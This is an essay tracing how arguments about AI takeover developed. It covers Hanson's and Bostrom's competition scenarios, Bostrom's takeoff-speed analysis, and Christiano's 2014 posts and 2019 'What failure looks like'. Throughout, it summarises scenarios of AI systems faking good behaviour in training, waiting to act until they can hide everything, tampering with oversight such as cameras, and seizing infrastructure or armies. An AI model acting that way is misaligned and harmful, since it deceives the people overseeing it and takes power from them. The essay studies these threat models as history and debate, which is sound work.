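Robin Hanson made an argument from competition in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). An upload is a working copy of a particular human brain in software. Hanson argued that people might make one long before they understood intelligence well enough to program it. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and will agree to be copied whenever the copy's wages would make its life worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Unless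 somebody stops them by force, a few such lawyers will keep copying themselves until the wage falls to about the lowest that any of them will accept. Many other contract lawyers then lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working could be copies of one person.

The same process selects values, because uploads who spend money on things that do not raise their long-term productivity leave fewer copies. Lenders speed this up, because they get the best returns from capable people with what Hanson called "the most extreme and pliable values". He expected a sharp transition, starting on the day it became profitable to make uploads, but he expected it to spread through the whole labour market rather than stay inside one project. He thought a delay would make the transition more sudden, because the supporting technology would be more mature by then.

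Fourteen years before his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had described how competition could push people to the edge of their own economy, but he recommended accepting it. Ordinary people would lose their wages, yet those who owned shares, property and loans to uploads could stop working and still grow richer. He advised anyone who did not want to become a much-copied upload to get used to the idea of "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". He doubted that uploads would seize everything by force, for the same reason that short people do not rise up one night and kill the tall, which is that anyone who helps to kill one group may belong to the next.

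His readers on the Extropians mailing list, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wrote, knew this way of thinking. In *Re: Moravec article available*, from May 2000, Hanson picked out a passage in which Moravec argues that even immortals would have to change "in directions not of your own choosing" to survive, because their competitors keep improving. The message he was replying to credits "Eliezer", presumably Yudkowsky, with citing the article. Yudkowsky had probably read the argument by then, though we can't tell from this what he thought of it.

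In November 1998, in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom mentioned a paper in which Hanson described a Darwinian race to colonize space. Bostrom noted that such a race would be wasteful for the world as a whole, and contrasted it with a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. His *Existential Risks*, first drafted in 2001, separated "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, from "whimpers", in which a civilization more advanced than ours evolves gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have almost or entirely disappeared.

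Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two whimpers in detail. In one, uploads can buy arithmetic, language and even personal decisions from specialized mental modules more cheaply than they can produce them. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans, but over time they lose out to rivals that buy it. Eventually only modules trading with one another remain. There may be enormous wealth and technical ability, but nobody is conscious to benefit from it. In the other scenario, the workers are conscious, but competition has eliminated humour, love, play and everything else that does not raise output.

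Bostrom argued that these outcomes are less strange than they seem, because present living standards depend on people having fewer children than they could support. Uploads could copy themselves as fast as they could get hardware, and he thought their population might double in days or less. At one doubling a week, a single upload would become about 4.5 quadrillion in a year if the hardware existed, and no economy grows that fast. Even a civilization expanding into space at the speed of light gains resources only polynomially, while its population can grow exponentially. Without limits on copying, average income therefore falls towards subsistence.

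The available text of the essay is a revision from about 2009, so it may not show what the essay said before 2008. Bostrom says in a note that a draft circulated in May 2001, and he thanks Hanson and Wei Dai, who has since recalled early fears about competition. *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, which Michael Wilson posted to the SL4 mailing list on 1 October 2004, quotes Bostrom as saying that he had just finished an essay that had lain half-written since 2001. It also mentions the scenario of all work and no fun, the singleton, and the "eudaemonic" agents, Bostrom's term for those that keep consciousness and an interest in leisure. The main ideas were therefore in the 2004 version.

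### How close Bostrom came to the slow-takeoff case

In both Bostrom's essay and the slow-takeoff argument, the outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. Each upload or firm hands over a task because its rivals do, and any that refuses falls behind. Bostrom applied this to states as well. A state that gives up output to protect leisure and art loses ground to states that do not, and if its leaders see this coming, they may abandon the protections before any rival overtakes them. The firms in Ngo's argument face much the same pressure, and only an agreement that binds all the competitors would help.

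The essay's argument also holds without a fast takeoff, because Bostrom set that possibility aside himself. He listed "self-enhancing AI with an ill-conceived goal system" among the things that might end the world suddenly, and then wrote, "Let us therefore suppose that no sudden cataclysm puts an end to life." The rest of the essay is about what could go wrong anyway. He published it four years before Hanson attacked foom, so he cannot have invented the argument in response.

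Yet misalignment plays almost no part in either scenario. Bostrom's uploads buy various services, including an "executive-module" that scans a client's goals and manages the client's assets to fulfil them. In the slow-takeoff argument, this module would be the danger, because it might have learned something other than what its client wants, and the client might be unable to tell. Bostrom assumed that the module does its job. His uploads get what they pay for at every step, and together they lose consciousness or joy because these are expensive. He mentioned laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values, but only as one example of a measure that could not by itself prevent the bad outcome.

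The pace also differs. Bostrom's scenarios do not need an AI that improves itself, but they begin only after people have learned to upload minds, and he warned that the "long run" in which the less competitive lose "may actually be quite short". In the later case, biological people run firms and governments and hand over decisions to machine-learning systems over several years. Bostrom's whimper is gradual compared with an explosion, but a population that doubles every few days would leave little time to pass laws.

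Perhaps the most telling difference between the two arguments is the remedy. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control this kind of evolution, because any smaller power that tried would lose to its rivals. A singleton might be a world government, a stable alliance or even "a benevolent and overwhelmingly powerful superintelligent machine". In the fast-takeoff argument, an AI that dominates the world is a catastrophe if its goals are wrong. Bostrom's worry about competition gave him a reason to hope for a dominant AI with the right goals, so someone who held both views in 2004 would have feared a fast takeoff but also seen a use for it.

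### Who had written what

The writers disagreed widely about how fast people would lose out and how bad this would be. Most had no connection to the people later accused of changing their reasons.

| Writer | Pace | Worst outcome described | Among those later accused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Ages | People become well-kept domestic animals | No |
| Turing, 1951 | Perhaps centuries until machines think, then quick | Machines take control and people feel humbled | No |
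| Wiener, 1960 | Machines act faster than people can react | A country destroys itself | No |
| Good, 1965 | An explosion | Implied loss of control, if the machine is not docile | No, but they adopted his argument |
| Moravec, 1988 | Decades | Machines replace people, which he welcomed | No, but Bostrom cited him |
| Kaczynski, quoted by Joy in 2000 | A gradual drift | People cannot turn the machines off | No |
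| Hanson, 1994 | Sharp, but across the economy | People become rich and marginal | No, he was their critic |
| Bostrom, 2004 | Gradual, but possibly quite short | Nothing of value remains | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, 2006 | Not stated | A superintelligence destroys the world | Yes |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Not stated | An AI resists its owners and takes resources | Close to them |

A strict replacement account therefore has the dates wrong. Before the 2008 debate, two of the people accused of switching arguments had already made parts of the later case. Bostrom had argued in print that competition could destroy everything of value without a sudden disaster, and Yudkowsky had explained why an AI would learn the wrong goal. But they were writing about different dangers, and Bostrom twice classed badly designed AI as a "bang" and competition separately as a "whimper." In 2019, Christiano and others combined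 the two by describing misaligned systems that gain power through ordinary competition. None of the earlier writers had done this, though someone who had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky would have had most of the ideas needed.

It is harder to show that anyone worried about AI because of dependence or competition. Bostrom wrote that he would not claim his scenarios would happen, and he saw no strong reason to think evolution would or would not favour them. He wanted readers to be less confident that progress leads somewhere good, which is much weaker than predicting catastrophe. *Existential Risks* tentatively ranks badly programmed superintelligence fourth by probability among "bangs", or sudden extinction disasters, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the end of a computer simulation we might be living in. Yudkowsky's fear did rest on the argument about learned goals,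 since he told Hibbard that the proposal would destroy the world if anyone made it work. But he had a superintelligence in mind, and did not say whether he would have feared something weaker.

Wilson's message shows how someone in these discussions could hold both worries. He feared that minds without human subjectivity would compete for resources and eventually fill the universe with "selfish replicators", and he said Bostrom had covered much of what he had been trying to convey. But he was thinking of a world in which the first powerful AI had turned out well. If it turned out badly, he expected nothing beyond "a brief moment of terror, or more likely confusion".

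## What was written between 2009 and 2017

The next well-known version of the explosion argument hardly depended on speed. In a 2010 article on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level AI would lead to AI somewhat more intelligent than people (AI+), which would lead to superintelligence (AI++). According to Prinz (2013), Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each later one. In *The singularity*, his reply to twenty-six commentaries, Chalmers (2012) maintained that superintelligent systems would exist within centuries unless some specific condition prevented them.

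Chalmers kept the reasoning behind an intelligence explosion but not the claim that it would be fast. Hanson noted in *When Is “Soon”?* that Chalmers discussed only superintelligence "within centuries", whereas Yudkowsky had argued for a sudden local foom. A step that takes decades is slow on the scale Bostrom later proposed. But an argument that superintelligence will arrive is not yet a reason to fear gradual change, because it does not show who will control the superintelligence or whether people could correct their mistakes in the decades between steps.

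### How fast *Superintelligence* expects a takeoff to be

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, treated speed as a question in its own right. Having divided takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast ones by how long they last, he proposed a formula for what determines the duration:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI starts at the level of one person (I = 1). Its human developers supply one unit of effort, which at a recalcitrance of 10 adds one person's worth of intelligence every ten years. If the AI does the work itself, with effort equal to its own intelligence, then dI/dt = I/R, where R is recalcitrance. It reaches a hundred times its starting level after R × ln 100, or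 about 4.6R, years.

| Who supplies the effort | Recalcitrance | Time from 1 to 100 | Bostrom's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, at a constant rate | 10 | 990 years | Slow |
| The AI | 10 | 46 years | Slow |
| The AI | 1 | 4.6 years | Moderate |
| The AI | 0.001 | 1.7 days | Fast |
| The AI | 10 × I, rising as the AI improves | 990 years | Slow |

In this example, self-improvement makes the takeoff much shorter, but it is still slow. For the takeoff to finish in days, the AI must also become ten thousand times easier to improve. If each gain makes the next one proportionally harder, self-improvement achieves only what people could have done at a constant rate.

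So Bostrom had to argue that recalcitrance would be low around the human level, and he gave several reasons. Programmers might lack one crucial insight until everything else is ready, and finding it could then take the AI from below human level to far above it. Or a system might contain a general reasoning component that improves unnoticed for years because specialized components still give better answers. Once the general component overtook them, the whole system would suddenly start to improve at its pace. He also quoted Yudkowsky's suggestion that we overestimate the distance between a stupid person and a clever one, so an AI might take a long time to surpass mice and chimpanzees and then surpass all humans within a month or so.

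Other reasons to expect a fast takeoff concern resources that an AI could start using all at once. Bostrom imagined a descendant of TextRunner, a research program that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. It reads as fast as the original but with the understanding of a ten-year-old, and it masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He called such a stock of ready-made material a content overhang. There may also be a hardware overhang, in which enough computers to run huge numbers of copies already exist by the time somebody writes human-level software. If the program ran on an ordinary PC, a million dollars could buy it a thousand times more computing power, or more. If it already needed a supercomputer, the same increase would cost far more.

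Bostrom also expected optimization power to rise. Success would attract money and researchers, and the system would eventually pass what he called the crossover, after which most of its improvement comes from its own work. He thought better organizations could hardly produce anything faster than a slow takeoff, because their members work at human speed, and that genetic enhancement would also be slow, because children take years to grow up. A slow takeoff was therefore most plausible if superintelligence came by a route other than machines. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that nobody could rule out a slow one.

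Katja Grace doubted this within months of the book's publication. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of an online reading group she ran on the book, she set out the argument in ten steps and said she did not think it held. She thought the most controversial step was that progress before the crossover would either be explosive or bring the crossover close. As an example of the difficulty, she supposed that Google made searching 10% faster. If its employees spent about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. She also used renewable energy to examine whether money speeds up research. Public funding had risen steeply around 1980, but the measures of technical progress showed surprisingly little response. That is only one case, though she had picked it before she knew the result.

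A commenter on her post raised perhaps the simplest objection to the overhangs, which is that a machine able to read extremely fast would probably have read most of the internet before it reached human level. The overhangs are large only if developers leave cheap resources unused until the last moment, and developers have strong reasons to use them sooner.

### One dominant AI or many

The book's main argument goes from an intelligence explosion to a single winner. In the preface, Bostrom writes that "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. The chapter on speed leads to one on decisive strategic advantage, then to an AI takeover scenario, and then to whether catastrophe is the default outcome of an intelligence explosion. Most of the remaining chapters are about working out how to control such a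 machine, or give it the right values, before anyone builds it.

Chapter 11, which fills 26 of about 260 pages, deals with multipolar outcomes, in which no single power dominates. It begins with what happens to wages when machines can cheaply replace people. *Superintelligence 17*, a January 2015 post from the same reading group, summarizes the economics. The scenario largely resembles those Hanson described in 1994 and Bostrom in 2004, with falling wages, rich owners of capital and a population of digital minds that outgrows its resources. The chapter adds that people without capital would depend on charity or redistribution, and that the population need not outgrow its resources if parents, rather than a common pool, provide for each new mind. Bostrom later returns to the unconscious outsourcers of his 2004 essay and asks whether one power might still come to dominate.

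So he had kept his worry about competition for at least ten years, and it still didn't need a fast takeoff. But the book relied on it much less than on the main argument. If we remove everything that depends on one AI pulling ahead, as Adamczewski later did in detail, we lose the "one chance" and most of the book's urgency. We still have the claim that an AI may have almost any goal, and a chapter about poverty, overpopulation and the possible disappearance of consciousness, which are enough for alarm, but about a different future. In the chapter on speed, competition also makes the takeoff faster, because firms that at first limit their use of emulated workers may drop their scruples as rivals catch up.

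Readers seem to have taken the same message from the book. *What is superintelligence?* (2016), a popular blog summary, ties the urgency to a faster takeoff and treats a slow one as leaving time to wait. Grace, however, warned that Bostrom's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes probably did not reflect a wider consensus that a single dominant power was more likely or more important.

### Tomasik's change of mind

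In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Brian Tomasik explained why he had changed his mind about how fast AI would advance. Tomasik, an essayist concerned mainly with preventing suffering, says that he had long inclined towards Yudkowsky's picture, partly out of respect and without examining the details. In early 2014 a friend objected that computing power severely limits human-level minds, so advances would come slowly and spread through society. Tomasik came to expect a "soft takeoff", in which many parts of society change together in response to small improvements.

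Much of his essay answers Bostrom. He argued that a machine that could read like a six-year-old would come before one that could read like a ten-year-old, and that its owners would already have given it the internet. He expected a surge of funding to multiply hardware by perhaps ten or fifty, which would turn one human-level AI into fifty, but he expected the surge to come before AI reached human level. He also questioned why self-improvement should mark a turning point, since people already improve machines far less intelligent than themselves, which ought to be easier than improving something as intelligent as oneself. He admitted that digital minds would have a real advantage in speed and copying, but argued that any rich group close behind the leader could use it too.

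Tomasik remained worried. He thought that a human-level AI able to copy itself across the internet might seize control of infrastructure, and wrote, "No 'foom' is required." In a section on rogue AIs that take off slowly, he described machines that become useful trading partners, put people out of business, gain political influence and soon control the world. He compared this to one species or one country displacing another.

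Tomasik's change of view is close to what critics mean by replacement. He stopped expecting a fast takeoff but kept his belief that uncontrolled AI was likely, and supported it with a slower scenario. But he changed his argument openly, and four years before Christiano's definition. His practical conclusion was also weaker in one respect. He did not consider early work on the problem astronomically valuable, because he expected society to take it up as AI advanced.

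It is less clear when Tomasik first described the slower scenario. The first version of his essay is dated 14 May 2014, but he last updated it on 3 January 2019, and it cites works from 2015, 2016 and 2017. He very probably already expected a soft takeoff in 2014. In a note from February 2015, he says he wrote the paragraphs just before it mostly in May 2014, and elsewhere he says he finished his section on the intelligence explosion a few weeks before learning what Bostrom's fourth chapter contained. The section on slow rogue AIs has no such note, and part of it answers a post from 2015. Judging from the text alone, he could have written the section at any time up to January 2019, by which point the slow-takeoff case was well known. Dating it earlier would require a copy of the page saved in 2014.

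### Christiano's posts of 2014

Paul Christiano's early posts are better evidence, because their dates are firmer and he later became the best-known advocate of the slow-takeoff case. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, asked why the distribution of wealth and influence changes. In a simple model, anyone who owns 1% of the world's resources and reinvests everything will still own 1% later. In reality, people prevent this. Owners of 1% of the capital receive only about 0.3% of world output, because most of it goes to wages. Owners also pay taxes and eventually die, and their heirs and managers want different things.

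Machine intelligence could remove each of these obstacles. Income that now goes to workers would go to owners of capital, who could build managers that share their values and never die. The values that guided the use of resources soon after human-level AI arrived might then keep guiding it for a very long time. Christiano mainly worried that by then influence might have passed "in large part to machines with alien values". He called this a whimper, Bostrom's term, because it need not involve a disaster on any particular day.

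An argument for gradual catastrophe has to explain why people could not put things right afterwards. In Christiano's post they no longer own enough to do so, whereas in *Superintelligence* one AI overpowers them. Christiano also joined the two dangers that Bostrom had kept apart in 2002, misaligned machines and slow loss through competition, almost five years before *What failure looks like*. He called the idea plausible but "very far from certain".

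*Three impacts of machine intelligence*, written three months later, made his gradualism explicit. He expected growth to accelerate, wages to fall, and values other than human ones to help shape the future, but he thought none of this was likely to happen "in discrete jumps". He still expected change to be fast, with growth rates rising at least tenfold. From 3% a year, that would mean output doubling in under three years. He thought a future four-year period might bring more change than the last two hundred years. One of his reasons was that output had taken more than 1,500 years to double ten thousand years ago, but only about 15 years in the twentieth century. Bostrom had opened his book with similar figures from Hanson but placed little weight on them.

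Christiano regarded the third impact as the most speculative and the most important. Today, he argued, it would be surprising if PepsiCo controlled 30% of the world's resources and used them for a purpose no human cared about, because the company is made up of people who are legally obliged to serve other people. An automated company might not be tied to human interests in this way. People could not easily supervise the AIs either, because some fraction of 7 billion humans would be trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers. Unsupervised AIs would outnumber and outperform closely supervised ones. He thought most people would not much mind who held the resources, and that the machines could argue persuasively for rights of their own.

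He feared that our descendants would pursue dull values we had given them "because they were easily specified and instrumentally useful at the time". This is very nearly the slow failure he described in 2019, in which machine learning serves whatever people can measure. The earlier tone is milder, though. He expected the first two impacts to do more good than harm, thought regulation or coordination might prevent the third, and said he would be "sad" to see it.

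The copy of this post on the Centre for Effective Altruism's website is dated 23 August 2013, but a bibliography gives the date as 23 August 2014. The later year must be right, because Christiano mentions that "Humans need not apply", a video about automation released in August 2014, has been making the rounds. The address of the original post on capital contains the date 14 May 2014, and a bibliography gives the same date. A repost is dated 15 May 2014, but people can set such dates by hand. So the post on capital came out shortly before *Superintelligence*, and the other post shortly after it. This order is little evidence of who influenced whom, because Bostrom thanks Christiano in the book for extensive discussions.

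Christiano traced the first two impacts to Hanson's writing on emulations, said he had picked up many of his points from Carl Shulman, and thought most of them were much older. These origins favour the turnover account for Christiano himself, with some continuity through Shulman. They count against the idea that somebody devised these reasons around 2018 to rescue Yudkowsky's conclusion.

In late 2016 Christiano began to write about aligning "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced AI that people might build by scaling up known methods such as neural networks, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. This assumption rules out Bostrom's missing insight, but it does not guarantee a slow takeoff, because a prosaic AI could still acquire far more hardware or improve itself. It mainly let researchers start work before any takeoff began, by studying how existing methods produce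 the wrong goals. Christiano wanted an aligned system to perform nearly as well as an unaligned one, so that choosing safety would not put anyone at a competitive disadvantage.

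## The slow-takeoff case of 2018 and 2019

Christiano had been a gradualist since at least 2014, but he made his fullest case for a slow takeoff in a blog essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, on 24 February 2018. He wrote it partly to get people who expected a fast takeoff to explain their reasons, which he felt he did not understand. Most of the essay is about how AI will progress, not why AI would be dangerous. His best-known account of the danger, *What failure looks like*, followed on 17 March 2019.

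### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

The 2018 argument has two premises. The first is that worse versions of a machine are easier to build than better ones, so before anyone has an extremely powerful AI, somebody will have a slightly less powerful one. The second is that this weaker AI would already transform the world, affecting economic growth and military strength almost as much. If both premises are true, the world will have changed radically before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI. Christiano thought that most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He believed the real disagreement was about what the world would be like in the years before very powerful AI. He expected AI to have disrupted everything by then, whereas believers in a fast takeoff imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that one project was about to take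 a decisive lead. In a later note, Christiano wrote that on the slow view, general AI systems would be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive.

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in 2021. He thought the first premise was true in some sense but usually irrelevant, and he rejected the second. He argued that a chimpanzee's brain has perhaps 95% of what a human brain has, but chimpanzees have less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He also argued that incentives can change suddenly. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing will wait, because its operators would catch it, but it will act once it can hide everything.

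Christiano had already called the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. He answered that evolution selects for the reproductive success of individuals, not for usefulness, and that the ability of large groups to do science was close to a side effect. A quantity that nobody is optimizing can jump while the optimized one improves smoothly. AI developers, however, would be trying hard to make their chimpanzee-level system useful, and he thought the resulting system would almost certainly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018.

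Christiano also argued that if progress in intelligence is normally smooth, and the side-effect explanation then has probability p of being right, the jump from chimpanzees to people had at least probability p of happening anyway. Observing the jump can therefore multiply the odds of a discontinuity in AI by at most 1/p. Someone who gives the explanation a 50% chance should at most double those odds. Yudkowsky replied that explanations made to excuse an awkward fact often deserve a low p. He also argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the jump proves that a fairly small change to a brain can open up a huge range of abilities. That shows such steps exist, but it doesn't answer Christiano's claim that developers would come across them early, while their systems were still weak.

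A commenter offered a version of the argument that was harder to answer: ordinary people have brains about the size of John von Neumann's but are much worse at inventing technology. Christiano admitted that his answer was weaker here, since evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability. He tried an analogy with running. In one half-marathon, a difference of four standard deviations in speed was about 50%, and successive gains of that size in the land speed record had taken about eight years each. If information technology improves ten times faster than cars, an AI might go from ordinary human ability to von Neumann's in under ten months. Christiano published this estimate, though he had expected one more favorable to his case and said it seemed to undermine his point.

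Another argument for a jump is that AI might lack one ingredient until the very end, as Bostrom had suggested. Christiano replied that this had seldom happened with other technologies, and that earlier AI applications had not depended much on single insights. If the missing ingredient were generality, developers would accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early. Yudkowsky offered counterexamples, including the transformer, which is the network design behind modern language models, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and had surprised specialists in that field. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also found the arguments for a large jump unpersuasive, but considered the question open.

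Christiano answered the argument from recursive self-improvement by saying that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops do not behave this way. He gave the example of a nuclear pile, where what matters is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. At 0.999, a thousand neutrons practically die out after ten thousand generations, while at 1.001 they grow to about 22 million. Christiano responded by asking how fast the whole system of people and machines was already improving. He said that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, but he saw no reason why AI should overtake human researchers only once it could double its ability in ten seconds.

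If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, this series has the same shape as Yudkowsky's 2008 example of software engineers who run on the chips they design. So Christiano rejected the idea that recursive self-improvement would begin suddenly, in a world that AI had hardly changed, but not recursive self-improvement itself or even an explosion at the end of it. But he later put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own economic definition, at about 30%, and gave perhaps 10% to 20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky expected. He also thought a fast takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research and then one day changed their minds.

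Christiano expected the transformation in a slow takeoff to be obvious well before any disaster, so that researchers could try different approaches to safety and governments could respond. But he thought all this would happen within a few years, and that "we could easily drop the ball" without preparation. Some readers had taken "slow takeoff" to mean that existing institutions would cope and nobody needed to worry. Another reader pointed out that a slow takeoff might be worse than a fast one, because a safe AI would have to compete with unsafe ones already at work and stay safe while doing so, whereas in a fast takeoff a safe AI that came first would only have to stop people from building an unsafe one. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier.

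### Getting what people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a future in which people fail at intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Its first part starts with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice, which can be done by trying many messages and keeping those that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded, so someone has to understand the question. Similarly, reducing *reported* crime is easier to learn by trial and error than preventing crime, and increasing wealth on paper is easier than increasing real control over resources.

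Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it improves measurable work much more than work whose results are hard to measure. People can still steer society by discussing what they want. As the machines improve, this reasoning becomes weak compared with the machines' pursuit of measurable goals, and institutions come to follow their measurements. Companies seek profit as a sign that they are serving customers, but eventually earn it by manipulating those customers and capturing regulators. Police forces that aim for fewer complaints learn to suppress them.

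People notice some of this and correct the measures, which works for a while. But the corrections also become too complicated for human reasoning, so people give that job to machines, which again learn from something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Looking prosperous is easy to measure, and people do get richer for a time, so well-informed observers may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. In the end, human values are only one influence on the future, and not a strong one.

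The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in a comment whether this was a prediction or a description of the present. Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, noted that human organizations already pursue whatever they can measure. He didn't see why powerful AI should make this worse, since a general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano answered that machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works. He granted that AI need not always be like this, and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. The first part of his argument therefore depends on how people build AI, and would be much weaker if a method learned hard-to-measure goals equally well.

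### Systems that seek influence

The second part concerns how training selects policies, or ways for a system to behave. Training tries out a vast number of them and keeps those that score well. A policy that wants influence for some purpose of its own and understands its situation will try to score well, since training would otherwise discard or change it. In a later comment, Christiano gave the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run and concludes that it should perform well now. Its score looks the same as the score of a policy that wants what its makers want.

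Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He was pessimistic because many different goals give a system reason to seek influence, and few of them match the intended one. He took some comfort in the gradual way training changes a system's policy, since the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to pretend. But if it had not learned the goal perfectly by then, a little more influence-seeking might raise its score just as much as a better grasp of the goal.

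Once such systems exist, tests may not get rid of them, because a test that rewards systems for seeming nice also rewards those that only pretend to be. People could use other AIs to look for them, but those AIs would come from the same kind of training. Occasionally a system would fail openly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. The better people dealt with these small failures, the fewer medium-sized failures they would see as warnings.

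The danger becomes acute when society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. Until then, a system that seeks influence gains most by cooperating. After that point, it may gain more by seizing what it can during a collapse. Christiano expected a war, natural disaster or cyberattack to start the first failures. These would put other systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and they would fail too. He also described a quieter version in which generals issue an order, nothing happens, and their emergency response doesn't work either.

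Ngo questioned whether dependence on AI systems would lead to collapse. He argued that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. He compared them to the world's leaders, who could all launch coups at the same moment but do not. Wei Dai replied that military commanders in China's warlord era had done something similar without any close agreement, and that the leaders of rich democracies refrain mainly because they would gain little. Ngo thought AIs could coordinate fairly easily if each had the power of a country, but not if each had the power of a company. He later returned to the post, complained that Christiano had not specified whether the AIs would need to control armies or basic infrastructure for a failure to be permanent, and lowered his confidence in the scenario. Christiano had warned that any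 precise story would be improbable. Leaving the details vague protects him from being wrong about them, but it also makes the likelihood of the scenario as a whole hard to judge.

### Where the mechanisms came from

Near the beginning of the post, Christiano wrote in brackets that none of its concerns was novel. This supports the continuity account, but he named few sources. One reviewer, writing as niplav, could not tell whether he meant published work or ideas familiar only among his colleagues.

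| Mechanism | Whom or what he credits | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals displace real ones | Wei Dai, for making clear the contrast between persuading people and helping them find the truth | Christiano's 2014 worry about dull values that were easy to specify |
| Training produces systems that seek influence | "Optimization daemons" | Christiano's own earlier work, as one reader recalled |
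| Systems behave well until they can afford not to | Nobody | Bostrom's treacherous turn, 2014 |
| Countries that hold back fall behind | Nobody | Bostrom's essay on human evolution, 2004 |
| Failure comes with a bang or a whimper | Nobody | Bostrom's paper on existential risks, 2002 |

A daemon, in this sense, is something that a search for good solutions produces by accident and that pursues a goal of its own. The commenter John Maxwell recognized the idea only after Christiano explained further. Wei Dai then suggested that the post should mention it, so Christiano may have added the credit afterwards. A reader called orthonormal was not quite sure but thought the idea came from Christiano's earlier thinking about an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program.

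The closest link to the older argument is in the second part of *What failure looks like*, though Christiano did not mention the link. In the comments, Kokotajlo matched that part step by step with Bostrom's takeover story, and Zack Davis called it the classic treacherous turn, spread piecemeal across society instead of taking place in one AI. So at least one mechanism in the slow-takeoff case, whether borrowed or discovered independently, also appears in the best-known book of the fast-takeoff side.

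Christiano still thought a fast takeoff would make matters worse. He wrote that if progress were quick enough, his expectations would resemble the "caricature" of a single AI that surprises its makers, with the same basic problems occurring inside one laboratory. But he was "scared even if we have several years". When Wei Dai raised further scenarios, including a sudden jump caused by spare hardware, Christiano explained that he had deliberately chosen a scenario close to business as usual so that readers could separate objections to *any* risk from objections to aggravating factors such as war or a fast takeoff.

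He deliberately constructed an argument that did not depend on a fast takeoff, so that people who disbelieved in one would have to answer the rest of his case. Critics suspect he did this because he had relied on a fast takeoff and could no longer defend it. But he had published a gradual route to the same danger in 2014, and he still thought a fast takeoff fairly likely in 2019.

### A milder ending or a milder description?

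Adamczewski noticed that writers who dropped the discontinuity seemed unsure whether the harm would be existential. He was writing a month before Christiano's post, so he could not have taken account of Christiano's exchange with Carl Shulman in the comments. Shulman complained that Christiano's wording "systematically misleads readers" into picturing a takeover without robot armies. He argued that any army worth having would be robotic by that stage, so AIs in conflict with people would control a military force that people could not defeat. He quoted a *Vox* article by Dylan Matthews, who had read the first part of the post as a forecast of human irrelevance rather than extinction, and had taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people.

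Christiano conceded most of this. He had meant influence to include control of the military, and he agreed that robot armies were important to his second part. He also called his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" an understatement. He doubted only that a literal war was necessary, because he thought people would probably lose control before AIs could beat a united humanity in a straightforward fight.

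Christiano defended the first part for longer. He thought people could probably build AIs that really did avoid killing anyone, for instance by training them to do things that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine even when society was going badly wrong. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had described how such an AI might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that a weaker AI could probably spot the early signs of tampering, so this safeguard would fail only quite late. But he accepted that a robot takeover would follow the first part "shortly later in objective time", perhaps within about a year, because he expected extremely rapid progress by then. He called the first part misleading in that sense, since if somebody has built a structure around the sun to capture its energy by 2050, it is not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048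 and 2049.

The outcome Christiano described is hardly milder than the one Yudkowsky feared. The first part of Christiano's account describes the last period in which people could still have done something, and readers mistook that for the end of the story. He wrote it this way partly because he thought the decisive mistakes would come before any robot army existed. He also thought that people who imagine killer robots underestimate the problem, since stopping an AI from killing everyone is not the hard part of giving it a goal. And he wanted a description that would be reasonably accurate whatever one believed about explosive growth. These reasons are sensible, but they also explain how a reader could conclude that people worried about AI had retreated to a milder prediction.

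The slow-takeoff case also ends nearly as suddenly as the fast-takeoff one, but it adds a period of years beforehand in which AI is visibly everywhere and people can see parts of it failing. Shulman doubted that this period would be stable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it at once to make better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage. Those who had lost the power to do this would, he thought, lose nearly everything. He could imagine one exception, a balance of power in which, for example, AIs took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own machines.

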